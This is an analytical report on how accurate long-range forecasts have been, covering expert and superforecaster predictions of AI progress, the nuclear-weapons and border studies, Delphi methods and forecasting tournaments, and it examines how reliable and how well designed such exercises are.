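Specialists did better than other forecasters on nuclear weapons at every horizon but no better on borders. They gave an average chance of 72% to the countries that went nuclear within 25 years, while the others gave 52%. For the cases that didn't, the specialists gave 9% and the others 13%, so the specialists weren't simply predicting more nuclear powers.

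*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), by Tetlock and his co-authors, reanalyzes the data to measure how well forecasters separated the cases that changed from those that didn't. The score is the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability of change to a randomly chosen case that changed than to one that didn't, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. On 25-year forecasts about nuclear weapons, specialists scored 0.97 and the others 0.89. On borders, both groups' scores fell from 0.86 at five years to 0.75 at 25.

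They favor an explanation by the political scientist Daniel Treisman. A country needs certain technical means to build a nuclear bomb, and its leaders must think the bomb is worth the sanctions. A specialist can learn these conditions and check them country by country. But borders change for many local reasons, so someone who understands secession in Quebec may know little about Eritrea. On this view, expertise helps most when events follow a regular pattern that outsiders can't easily see.

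The study is rare but thin evidence of skill at such a long range. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country and could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, so 65% of their answers were zero. Tetlock also chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a better chance of doing well.

On a related question in 1997, the nuclear specialists gave a 5% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, and the others gave 13%. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better, but a single use would have reversed the ranking. The two groups gave nearly the same chance for the next 100 years, 40% and 42%, so knowing which group had forecast better so far wouldn't have helped anyone choose between their long-run answers.

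Questions about large AI training runs resemble the nuclear ones, because the runs need chips, electricity and money, which a specialist can track. AI's effect on employment looks more like the border questions, since it depends on many local decisions. The date of AGI is hard to put in either group, because nobody knows what the necessary conditions are.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

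The Forecasting Research Institute compared specialists and superforecasters on AI in a tournament that ran from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate or existential risk in general. They forecast alone, then in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's reasoning. The institute rewarded accuracy and explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

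After four months of discussion, the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group moved the other much, although both had an incentive to share their best arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The worried participants, all specialists, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. This gap is larger partly because the institute chose people for their disagreement.

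Nobody can score those forecasts yet, but 38 of the tournament's 172 questions have resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome of each of four AI questions. Three of the questions concerned benchmarks, standard sets of test problems for AI.

| What AI achieved | Experts in the field | Superforecasters |
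|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected slower progress in AI than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. Both groups expected faster progress in green technology than occurred. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 320,000 tonnes and the experts 600,000.

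On all six of these questions, the experts expected more technical progress than the superforecasters did. This made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. The pattern suggests that the AI experts did well partly because specialists tend to expect progress in their own field, and in AI that expectation happened to be right. The AI and climate experts were different people, so the pattern doesn't show that any one person was too optimistic.

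Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting within their own field had almost identical accuracy. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but neither beat two simple rules: predicting no change and extending the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Still, an organiser should check the trend-line forecast before paying for a panel.

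The tournament also asked about the cost of the largest AI training run. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, compared the answers with an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI. Epoch put the largest reasonable run of 2023 at $60 million. The median superforecaster had expected only $35 million by the end of 2024, and the median expert $60 million. One team argued that training costs had stayed around $10 million for several years, and another that technology companies were cutting their budgets. Both arguments were reasonable in 2022, so it is hard to tell whether the forecasters judged badly or were unlucky.

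### Which tasks AI researchers expected to fall first

The AI Impacts surveys have a longer record, because Grace asked AI researchers about the same 32 milestones in 2016 and 2022. The blogger Scott Alexander graded both rounds in 2023 in *Through a Glass Darkly*. He compared the year by which the researchers gave each milestone an even chance with the year AI reached it, though he admits that deciding when AI reached a milestone is subjective.

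The 352 researchers surveyed in 2016 forecast well. Six milestones arrived earlier than they had expected and six later, and only one outcome fell outside their 90% range. The exception was the video game Angry Birds, at which they had been sure AI would by then beat the best humans. They had named 2023 as the year in which AI would write a good high-school history essay, and Alexander's judges agreed.

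The 2022 respondents did much worse. Nine milestones arrived earlier than they expected and none later. This comparison is too harsh, because the earliest date on their list was 2024, so no milestone could have been late when Alexander graded the forecasts in 2023. The stronger evidence against them is that eight of the nine milestones arrived before the year by which the researchers had given even a 10% chance of arrival. Had their answers been well calibrated, no more than about three of the 32 milestones should have arrived that early.

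AI had already reached some of these milestones when the researchers answered. An AI beat top poker players in 2019, yet the researchers surveyed in 2022 expected this in 2027. They might have assumed that a survey wouldn't ask about something AI could already do. But ChatGPT, released about three months after the survey closed, reached five more milestones that the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years.

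Alexander suspects that many respondents choose a waiting time that sounds sensible and add it to the current year. If a problem seems hard but solvable, they may say six years no matter when they are asked. Between the two surveys, the predicted dates moved later by a median of three years, half the shift that a fixed wait would produce. If he is right, the researchers surveyed in 2016 might have looked accurate mainly because progress happened to match their usual wait.

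Even the good result for 2016 depends on when Alexander graded it. In 2023 he couldn't yet count milestones that AI hadn't reached and that the researchers had expected only in the distant future. One was proving new theorems fit for the top mathematics journals, which the 2016 respondents expected in 2066 and the 2022 respondents in 2037. If AI reaches such a milestone decades early, the 2016 survey will look less balanced.

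In the survey of December 2024, according to Todd, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI says that one of its models solved such a problem in September 2026, but nobody has formally validated the proof, and doing so could take several years. In October the company claimed results on hundreds of other open problems. *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, 2026) reports OpenAI's warning that results without a computer-checked proof could contain errors. The 2054 forecast now looks much too late, but it has not yet been shown to be wrong.

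### The expert panel in 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel provides newer results, because its members have answered questions about AI since the summer of 2025 and some of those questions have short deadlines. Todd, who scored the panel's forecasts in October 2026, is a member and so scored his own forecasts too. The institute's own figures are the safer source where it has published them.

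| Question | Forecast | Result so far | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026 | 14% (median expert) | At least 33% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 hours (superforecasters) | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May | Forecasting Research Institute |
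| Best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most of the panel) | 94% by September | Todd |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July | Todd |

The programming result looks worse for the panel than it probably was. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the experts, surveyed in November and December 2025, expected AI to reach 33% only by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached it soon after the survey closed. But a reader pointed out that there were only 15 problems, so 33% means five solved. The four best earlier models had solved one each, and three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 added only two to what AI could already solve. Todd gives a higher score,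 53% by the end of 2025, perhaps because the set of problems changes over time.

The FrontierMath test changed after people had forecast scores on it. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), a corrected version of June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems, so the September score comes from a slightly different test. The corrections can't explain a gap of 62 points, though. AI had already reached 40% at the end of 2025, a year ahead of Todd's 32%.

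In Todd's overall ranking, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, and AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow. The panel's figures don't always fit this ranking. Superforecasters and experts gave almost the same forecast for the length of software tasks at the end of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% reliability in 2028, while the median expert expected this in 2030. Superforecasters therefore tend to expect slower AI progress than experts do, but a planner can't assume that they will always give the later date.

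Not everyone has underestimated the speed of AI progress. In a separate survey of forecasts for 2025, described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the benchmark forecasts were fair with one clear exception. The median forecast for Cybench, a set of 40 computer-security challenges, was 20 points too low. Some respondents hadn't extended the existing trend, and many thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores that might worry regulators. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* admits that the organisers had also told respondents the best score so far was 35%, when a government institute had already measured 45%. That mistake could account for half of the error.

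### Company leaders and *AI 2027*

None of these comparisons treats builders as a separate group. The builders' record consists mostly of public statements by company leaders, which are often vague, and graders choose afterwards which ones to score. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by September 2026 and counted only one as correct. The website relies partly on language models to check its verdicts, so it is a better guide to what people predicted than to how accurate they were.

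Three of the four misses came from company leaders. Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. Sam Altman of OpenAI predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. Amodei was wrong about the date, but not by decades. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that AI wrote over 80% of the company's new code in May 2026. Anthropic made this count itself, and it probably uses AI more than most employers of programmers do.

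The fourth miss was the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's claim in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would do better within five years. The website marks it wrong because the number of American radiologists grew 17% between 2014 and 2023, from 30,723 to 36,024. That is good evidence against his advice about training, but it doesn't show whether AI could read scans better than radiologists by 2021, the technical part of his claim.

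The one correct forecast, of the olympiad gold medal, came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is a longtime writer on the dangers of AI and not a company leader. He had bet on it against the researcher Paul Christiano. A person can sensibly take such a bet while thinking the event unlikely, as long as the other side thinks it even less likely. We would therefore learn more about his forecast from his stated probability than from the label "correct".

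Todd judges company leaders more kindly, and thinks they were only slightly too optimistic. He says someone who took "in six months" to mean "in six to 18 months" would have done well. He also credits former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt as one of the few who foresaw in 2025 how fast AI would advance in mathematics, though part of that success depends on OpenAI's unconfirmed results. Todd's correction may work for predictions about the next year or two, but he chose it after seeing the outcomes, and nothing shows that tripling a leader's waiting time would also work for a date in 2040.

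The *AI 2027* scenario made more specific claims. The AI Futures Project graded its own story and found that events had moved 70% to 90% as fast as it described, according to Todd. At that pace, an event the story placed two years after publication would happen 27 to 34 months after publication. Revenue grew faster than in the story, which had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. The group deserves credit for making claims that others could check, but its members chose which claims to grade and how to average them. The story could also be right about 2026 and still be wrong about the intelligence explosion it placed in 2027.

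### When one fact decides many questions

Most of the AI results depend on a single fact, that AI advanced quickly in 2025 and 2026. When models improve quickly, they get better at mathematics, programming and answering questions about long texts all at once, and their makers earn more. A group that expects fast progress, for good reasons or bad, therefore wins on all of these questions, and it would have lost on all of them if progress had slowed.

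On the tournament's four AI questions, the experts gave the actual outcomes 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. If the questions were independent, a planner who began with equal trust in both groups could multiply these numbers, get odds of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, and be 98% sure that the experts were the better judges of AI. But if all four outcomes had one cause, they count as roughly one question, so the odds are only about 3 to 1 and the planner should be about 75% sure. The right figure is probably somewhere in between, since the benchmarks measure different skills.

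Asking more questions of the same kind hardly helps. Statisticians have a formula for how many independent questions a set of related ones is worth. If there are *n* questions and every pair has the correlation *r*, the answer is

*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*].

If *r* were, hypothetically, 0.8, ten questions would give as much information as 1.2 independent ones, and a hundred would give as much as 1.25. A leaderboard based on a hundred benchmark forecasts from one year of fast progress may therefore show little more than who tended to predict it.

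Forecasters who misjudge the overall pace of AI can still show skill on other questions, such as the order in which AI will master different tasks. Alexander found that the researchers of 2022 did poorly on this, with a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order they expected and the actual order. They expected AI to master Angry Birds first, but it still hadn't when he wrote. Their poor ranking is better evidence of a weakness in AI researchers' judgement than their late dates are, although AI had mastered only a few of the 32 tasks by then.

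Another test is whether forecasters can tell which measures will move fast. An analyst at Open Philanthropy studied an earlier AI tournament on Metaculus that paid for accuracy. The forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated computing power, counts of research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. Someone who predicted fast growth in everything would have done well on the benchmarks and badly on the other measures. An organiser who asks about both kinds of measure therefore learns more from each forecaster's score.

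Forecasters could also have had good reasons to predict fast progress. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or slow to the older trend. He put his own forecasts about halfway between the two, and AI stayed on the faster trend. A forecaster who saw why the faster trend would last deserves more trust than one who is always optimistic about AI progress, but their scores would be the same, so the organiser has to read their reasons to tell them apart.

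### From 2026 to 2050

These scores give planners some reason to bring forward forecasts of what AI will be able to do in the next two or three years, especially forecasts from people who expected the 2025 trend to slow down. They are much weaker evidence about whose date for AGI to believe. A forecaster who was right about fast progress until 2026 may still be wrong about whether it will continue through another 24 years of rising costs and new obstacles.

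The most direct evidence comes from the 2022 tournament. The institute sorted participants by their accuracy on the 38 resolved questions, compared their views on risks by 2100, and found correlations close to zero. The most accurate participants were about as worried as the least accurate, so the results gave no reason to prefer either the specialists' 3% or the superforecasters' 0.38%. The institute could have missed a weak link, because 38 questions measure skill only roughly and many of them weren't about AI.

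People's views on the near future may also have little to do with their views on the distant future. Hadshar entered the tournament's forecasts of spending and algorithmic progress into an Epoch AI model that estimates when AI will transform the economy. The economy counts as transformed when world output in one year is more than 15% above its previous high. With the superforecasters' numbers, the model gave a 53% chance of this by 2070, but when the institute asked superforecasters directly, they said 3.75%. With the experts' numbers, the model gave 65%, but the experts said 16%.

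They may have had good reasons to distrust the model, which assumes that enough computing power will lead to such AI, or they may never have compared their answers. Either way, if new data showed that they had underestimated spending, a planner still would not know how far to correct their forecast for 2070.

The groups disagree about consequences as well as speed. In the METR exercise described earlier, the eight experts gave a threefold acceleration of AI progress before 2029 a 20% chance, and the ten superforecasters gave it 8%. METR also asked about four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The median expert gave each of them a chance of more than 18%, and the median superforecaster less than 0.5%. Both groups gave higher answers when they supposed a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration, but a gap remained. The experts thought that such an acceleration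 implied AGI, and that AGI would change the world quickly. Many superforecasters expected physical limits and human decisions to slow that change.

METR's pilot was small, its experts were not typical of AI researchers, and none of its forecasts has been scored yet. But it shows why a planner can't assume that the forecasters who best predict benchmark results will also best predict AI's effects on society. A superforecaster who underestimated how fast AI would improve on programming tests might still be right about how long it takes to build power stations.

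The panel has so far changed its long-run view only a little. In 2025 and again in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters moved about twice as far, as one would expect if they had been more surprised.

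Most forecasters have been right so far about the wider economy. They expected AI to have no large effect on output or employment by 2026, and Todd, who agreed with them, says it hasn't had one. AI companies' revenue has been surprisingly high, but their combined $100 billion a year is less than a thousandth of world output, so forecasters could greatly underestimate revenue and still be right that the economy as a whole would hardly change.

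But expecting little change over a year or two is easy, and people can do it for opposite reasons. One economist may think AI will never matter much, and another that businesses need ten years to reorganise around it. Both were right about 2026, but their forecasts for 2040 would be very different. Small changes may also be hard to explain. People with at most a year's experience made up 15% of new hires at the 15 largest technology companies in 2019 and 2023, but only about 7% when the institute asked its panel about them in late 2025. Some panelists attributed the low share to AI and others to the general state of the economy.

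The tournament's next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Others cover the share of people in rich countries who are working or looking for work, and the share of American output from software and information services. The institute will then be scoring eight-year forecasts, which will test views about the economy as well as the speed of AI progress.

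## Ways to organise a long-range forecast

The same people may give different forecasts if they fill in a questionnaire alone, argue with each other for four months, or answer the same question every year. An organiser can choose from six main formats. The table compares their costs only roughly, because most of the cost is staff and expert time, which depends on the number of questions and how carefully people have to answer them.

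| Form | Cost and time | What it yields | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off survey | Cheap per person; weeks to collect, sometimes over a year to publish | Many separate opinions at one moment | People answer quickly, never hear objections, and the results go out of date |
| Delphi study | Moderate; three months to a year | Revised estimates with reasons | The group agrees on something wrong |
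| Forecasting tournament | Expensive; months to run and years to score | A record of who was accurate | Contestants concentrate on questions that resolve soon |
| Standing panel | Expensive, and the cost recurs every year | Changes in the same people's views, and scores | Members leave or lose interest |
| Open forecasting platform | Cheap for anyone adding a question; forecasts can arrive within days | A forecast that moves with the news | Nobody controls who answers, and dull questions attract few people |
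| National foresight programme | The most expensive; a year or more per round | A wide view of science and technology, and contacts between officials and researchers | Experts give each of several hundred topics little thought |

A one-off survey reaches the most people, but its results can be out of date by the time they are published. AI Impacts took 21 months to publish its newest survey, and the forecast date for HLMI had moved 13 years between two of its earlier rounds, held only a year apart. Survey respondents also never hear good objections to their answers from other respondents. They could hear them in a meeting, but the most senior or most talkative person may then decide the result.

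### RAND's Delphi study of 1963–64

The RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method to let experts learn from each other without meeting. *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (US National Research Council, 2010) lists three essential features of the method: anonymity, feedback between rounds, and the use of a statistic such as the median to represent the group's view.

In the best-known early example, *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) asked about the next 50 years. They set up six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. They approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Each panel received four questionnaires, about two months apart, and returned an average of 14 or 15 responses each time.

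In the science panel's first round, for example, members named inventions that the world urgently needed and that seemed feasible within 50 years. Gordon and Helmer merged the replies into a list of 49. In the second round, each expert spread the probability of each invention over a series of periods, from the mid-1960s to after 2013. The organisers worked out the year by which each expert gave the invention an even chance of having been made, then found the median of these years and the quartiles, the two dates that enclose the middle half of the answers.

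They judged that the panel already more or less agreed on ten of the 49. In the third round they announced the dates for these ten and invited objections. They pursued 17 of the other 39, rewording some and asking anyone with an unusually early or late date to explain it. In the last round the experts saw the majority's view next to the minority's reasons and answered again.

The table tracks two questions from the science panel and one from the automation panel. Each entry gives the median year, with the quartiles in brackets.

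| Question | Second round | Third round | Fourth round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting some hereditary defects by modifying genes | 1993 (1982–2033) | 2000 (1989–2015) | 2000 (1990–2010) |
| Widely accepted use of drugs to change personality | 2050 (1984–2050) | 2000 (1980–2033) | 1983 (1980–2000) |
| A machine that scores above 150 on standard IQ tests | Vaguer question; at least a quarter said never | 1995 (1985–2025) | 1990 (1984–2000) |

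Opinions moved closer together on most of the questions that Gordon and Helmer repeated, with the distance between the quartiles typically shrinking to five-eighths of its earlier size. But they had dropped many of the questions on which the experts disagreed most, so this figure probably overstates how well the method produces agreement. They also changed the wording between rounds, and some panel members left while others joined. The median forecast for personality drugs moved 67 years, and nobody can tell how much of that came from new wording, new people or good arguments.

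Experts also disagreed more about events further in the future. When the median forecast put an event *x* years away, the middle half of the answers ran on average from about two-thirds of *x* to five-thirds of *x* years. For example, if the median forecast in 1964 was 2000, the quartiles would be about 1988 and 2024.

### Some of its forecasts, judged now

The forecast about hereditary defects was very good. In 2000 doctors in Paris reported that they had treated children with an inherited immune disorder by putting a working gene into their bone-marrow cells. A minority of the panel had expected this to take longer or never happen, because they thought it would require intervening in the embryo, which doctors couldn't reach. The majority was right to give this argument little weight, since some defects turned out to be treatable after birth.

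The forecast about IQ tests was wrong, although the panel agreed about it even more closely. Three-quarters of the experts expected that by 2000 a machine would be able to read an ordinary IQ test in English and score above 150, but no machine of that time could. Clearer wording had cut the gap between the quartiles from 40 years to 16, so the experts probably had the same machine in mind by the end, but they were too optimistic about when it would come.

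This study is also the source of the "reliable" weather forecasts and "high-IQ machines" that Muehlhauser found too vague to grade. The experts agreed on a date for reliable weather forecasts in the second round, so the organisers never had to ask them what "reliable" meant. The IQ question ended up fairly precise, but became vague again when Gordon and Helmer summarised it in a description of the world in 2000. The final questionnaire is therefore a better basis for judging a Delphi study than the summary.

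The space panel was right about the near future. Most of its members expected a worldwide system of communication satellites by 1970, and one was working in 1969. They were close to the people building the rockets, and Gordon and Helmer thought the narrow ranges in the panel's forecasts reflected a timetable that the specialists expected to keep. But the panel also expected a permanent base on the Moon by 1984 and crewed flights past Mars and Venus. Although the specialists knew the plans, they couldn't know whether the funding would last. Congress began cutting NASA's budget in the late 1960s, and neither the base nor the flights happened.

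The population panel predicted 5.1 billion people in 2000, but the actual number was 6.1 billion. Steady growth of 2% a year, roughly the rate of the early 1960s, would have given about 6.4 billion, which is much closer. The panel forecast slower growth than the trend because it expected birth control to spread. That was a sensible argument, and birth rates did fall, but not fast enough to match the forecast.

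Gordon and Helmer thought that perhaps a majority of their study's questions were ambiguous, and that two months between rounds was too long. They also regretted not pressing harder for the reasons behind minority opinions. On the weapons panel, members who knew about secret projects had to keep quiet about them, and the other members didn't know what they were missing. An AI panel would have the same problem.

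### 272 experts on the risks of AI

The Delphi study of AI risks described earlier, which MIT FutureTech ran with the University of Queensland, was much larger and faster. Experts from 37 countries answered from September to November 2025. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* came out in June 2026, so the whole exercise still took about nine months. The study looked only five years ahead, but its design would also work for longer horizons.

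For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points between five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that governments and companies would carry on as now, and once assuming that they would take practical, cost-effective precautions. In the second and third rounds they saw charts of the group's answers, other people's comments and a summary of the comments. Of the 272 experts, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds. Many also became authors of the report, an easy reward to offer that may have helped to keep them in the study.

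The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nothing changed. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design, and it fell to 12% with precautions. The chance of at least one catastrophe depends on how the risks are related. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, it would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. If they all had the same cause, it could be as low as 10%. The organisers didn't ask the experts for this combined probability, and they warn readers against assuming it is high.

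The meaning of "catastrophic" is a bigger problem. It covered either more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which is less than a thousandth of a year's world output. An expert who gave a risk a 20% chance of catastrophe may have meant either. The organisers had tested the scale on six experts and raised the financial threshold from $10 billion because some risks already cost more than that every year. This left a gap between two levels, so a loss of $50 billion fits neither, and the organisers admit that the different kinds of harm at each level may not be equally bad. A planner can use the results to compare risks, but shouldn't take 21.5% as the chance of a disaster that kills a million people.

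One question failed completely, and without the experts' comments its ratings would have looked like a real result. The question concerned the welfare of AI systems, but the scale measured harm only to people, property, institutions and the environment. Several experts explained that their ratings reflected confusion about the question, not a view that the risk was unimportant. The organisers therefore left those ratings out of their main charts.

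The study's consensus rule also needs careful interpretation. On questions about who was vulnerable or responsible, experts chose a number from 1 to 5. The organisers declared a consensus if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median and more than 60% were exactly on it. Experts reached consensus in 81% of the cases with a median of 5 ("extremely vulnerable"), but in only 14% of those with a median of 3. Part of the difference follows from the rule. A median of 5 means that at least half of the experts chose 5, so the group is already close to the 60% threshold, whereas a median of 3 doesn't require half of them to choose 3.

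To save time, the organisers also filled in each expert's earlier answers in the later rounds. This probably reduced drop-out, but it also made it easiest to leave an answer unchanged. If an answer stayed the same for three rounds, the expert may have thought about it again or may just have clicked past it.

### Does Delphi improve accuracy or only agreement?

Agreement on its own is poor evidence that anyone has learned anything. Suppose that after each round every expert moves a fraction *k* of the way towards the group's median *m*. An expert who first gave the year *x* then gives

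*x* + *k*(*m* − *x*).

If every expert moves a fraction *k* of the way towards the median, the median stays the same and the distance between the quartiles shrinks to (1 − *k*) of its old size. If *k* is three-eighths, the distance shrinks to five-eighths, which is what Gordon and Helmer observed. Their experts did give reasons and some medians moved, so this isn't the full explanation. But a panel that ignored every reason and drifted towards the middle could have produced the same convergence.

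Delphi can improve accuracy if the people who know least revise their estimates most, because the median then shifts towards those who have good grounds for keeping theirs. It fails when the best-informed people give way out of politeness, or when people keep their estimates out of stubbornness.

Experiments moderately support Delphi. In a 1999 review, Gene Rowe and George Wright compared Delphi groups with the average of people working separately, and found that the Delphi groups were more accurate in 12 studies, less accurate in two and tied in two. Delphi groups also beat ordinary discussion groups in five studies, lost in one and tied in two. But in a 1991 review, Fred Woudenberg found no evidence that Delphi was more accurate than other ways of collecting judgements, and suggested that people converged mainly because they felt pressure to conform.

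Rowe and Wright's count is the better evidence, but in many of the experiments students answered almanac questions or made short-range forecasts. A student who sees that she is far from the median has good reason to think she is wrong, because other students may know the answer. Nobody knows the date of AGI, so the median may reflect no more knowledge than her own estimate. The experiments therefore support using Delphi to pool scattered knowledge, but show little about how well it works for forecasts 25 years ahead.

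The feedback experts see between rounds also affects their forecasts. In a 1996 experiment, Rowe and Wright found that people changed their forecasts less often when they saw others' reasons than when they saw only statistics, but the changes they made were more often improvements. An organiser could hide the median until everyone has read and answered the main arguments. The National Research Council notes researchers' worry that the emphasis on consensus suppresses valuable information. Publishing the first-round answers next to the final ones would at least let readers see which views disappeared.

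Agreement has some value if it comes from clearing up misunderstandings. According to *The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting*, a paper from the 1970s, a forecast should be judged by how well it separates genuine uncertainty from avoidable uncertainty. If two experts disagree because they are picturing different machines, a second round can remove the disagreement. If they picture the same machine and their forecasts still differ by 30 years, the planner needs to know that, and an organiser who pushes them to compromise hides the most useful result.

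### Japan's national surveys

Japan has used Delphi at national scale for longer than any other country. Its government carried out the first survey in 1970 and 1971 and has repeated it about every five years. In the first survey, more than 2,000 experts gave dates for over 600 developments in the following 30 years. In later surveys, experts have also assessed how important each development is and what obstacles it faces.

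Japanese researchers checked the first survey about twenty years later and found that a little over a quarter of the developments had fully happened, or roughly two-thirds including those that had partly happened. The gap between these two figures is even wider than the one Hines found in Kahn and Wiener's list. Both Japanese figures ignore timing, so a development that came ten years later than the experts predicted may still count. The institution that runs the surveys benefits if they look useful, so an outside check would be more convincing.

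A national programme has other purposes besides accuracy. Officials learn which researchers work on what, and companies learn what their competitors' scientists consider possible. The National Research Council argues that a forecast succeeds if it leads to better decisions than people would have made without it. This standard is reasonable but also convenient for organisers, because nobody can observe the decisions a government would otherwise have made.

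Governments have the further problem that their forecasts may change the outcome. If a ministry announces that a technology is likely, companies may invest in it and make it more likely. One of Gordon and Helmer's experts raised this objection, and they showed that it doesn't make honest forecasting impossible. Let *f*(*x*) be the true probability of the event if the government announces the probability *x*. The forecaster needs a number for which

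*f*(*x*) = *x*.

Suppose the event has a 20% chance if the government announces 0%, and each extra percentage point announced adds half a point to that chance, so that *f*(*x*) = 0.2 + 0.5*x*. If the government announces 40%, the probability is then also 40%. In practice no one knows *f*, and an expert who wants the investment has a reason to say 70%. The ministry can reduce this temptation by asking experts for the probability at a stated level of public funding.

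### Tournaments, open platforms and distant dates

Unlike most Delphi studies, a forecasting tournament rewards experts for being right. Contestants forecast the same questions and the organiser scores them, usually with the Brier score or something similar. But even with a good scoring rule, a badly designed prize can encourage contestants to exaggerate. Suppose 100 contestants all think an event has a 70% chance, and only the best score wins $1,000. If they all say 70%, they share the prize and get $10 each. If one contestant says 100% instead, she wins the whole prize if the event happens, so she gets $700 on average. Paying each contestant according to her own score avoids the problem.

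Teams help contestants share research and catch each other's mistakes, but they make the forecasts less independent. An organiser who wants independent forecasts should therefore collect them before the teams form, as the 2022 tournament did. Drop-out can also distort the results, because contestants with poor scores have the most reason to leave. If only those who stay are counted, the average score improves even though nobody has become a better forecaster. The organiser can prevent this by deciding in advance how to score missing forecasts.

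Paying forecasters for accuracy is much harder when questions resolve decades from now. At 5% interest, $1,000 due in 2050 is worth about $310 today, and a forecaster may doubt that the organiser will still exist by then. If the same tournament pays for questions that resolve next year, she will spend her time on those. Organisers can instead pay for useful explanations or use reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting other forecasters' answers, but neither method rewards accuracy about the distant event itself.

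An open platform such as Metaculus has the same difficulty and gives the organiser less control over who answers. A ministry could post its question about radiologists this week and might have dozens of forecasts by the end of the month, with updates whenever a new system appears. But it couldn't make a hospital manager answer, or find out whether anyone who answered had ever worked in a hospital. Popular questions attract thousands of forecasts and obscure ones only a few, regardless of which matters more for policy. A platform is therefore useful for tracking changes between more careful exercises, but it is a poor substitute for them when the question needs specialists.

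### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The 2050 date for AGI comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. It started in June 2025, and the institute plans to question it every month until 2028. When the institute described the panel in 2025, it had 339 experts in four groups: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. There were also 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public.

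Only 20 of the panel's experts (6%) worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, although 76 came from industry. If all 20 changed their date for AGI from 2050 to 2030, the experts' median would hardly move. The median is therefore a rough guide to what informed people in several professions think, but it reveals almost nothing about the views of people at those five companies.

In the first three surveys, the institute compared the four expert groups in pairs on questions about the speed of progress. It found a statistically significant difference in 32 of 408 comparisons, where chance alone would produce about 20, and concluded that the groups largely expect the same future. That conclusion seems fair for economists and computer scientists. The surveys don't show that people at companies building AI agree with them, because most of the industry group worked elsewhere.

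Repeating a survey has two advantages. The institute can compare the same people's answers a year apart, so a change in the median can't come from a change in who answered. It can also use the answers to one survey to write questions for the next. It once asked the panel to describe the cognitive limitations of AI in their own words, then turned the most common replies into a question whose answer would later be known. The organiser of a one-off survey has to guess which limitations the experts consider important.

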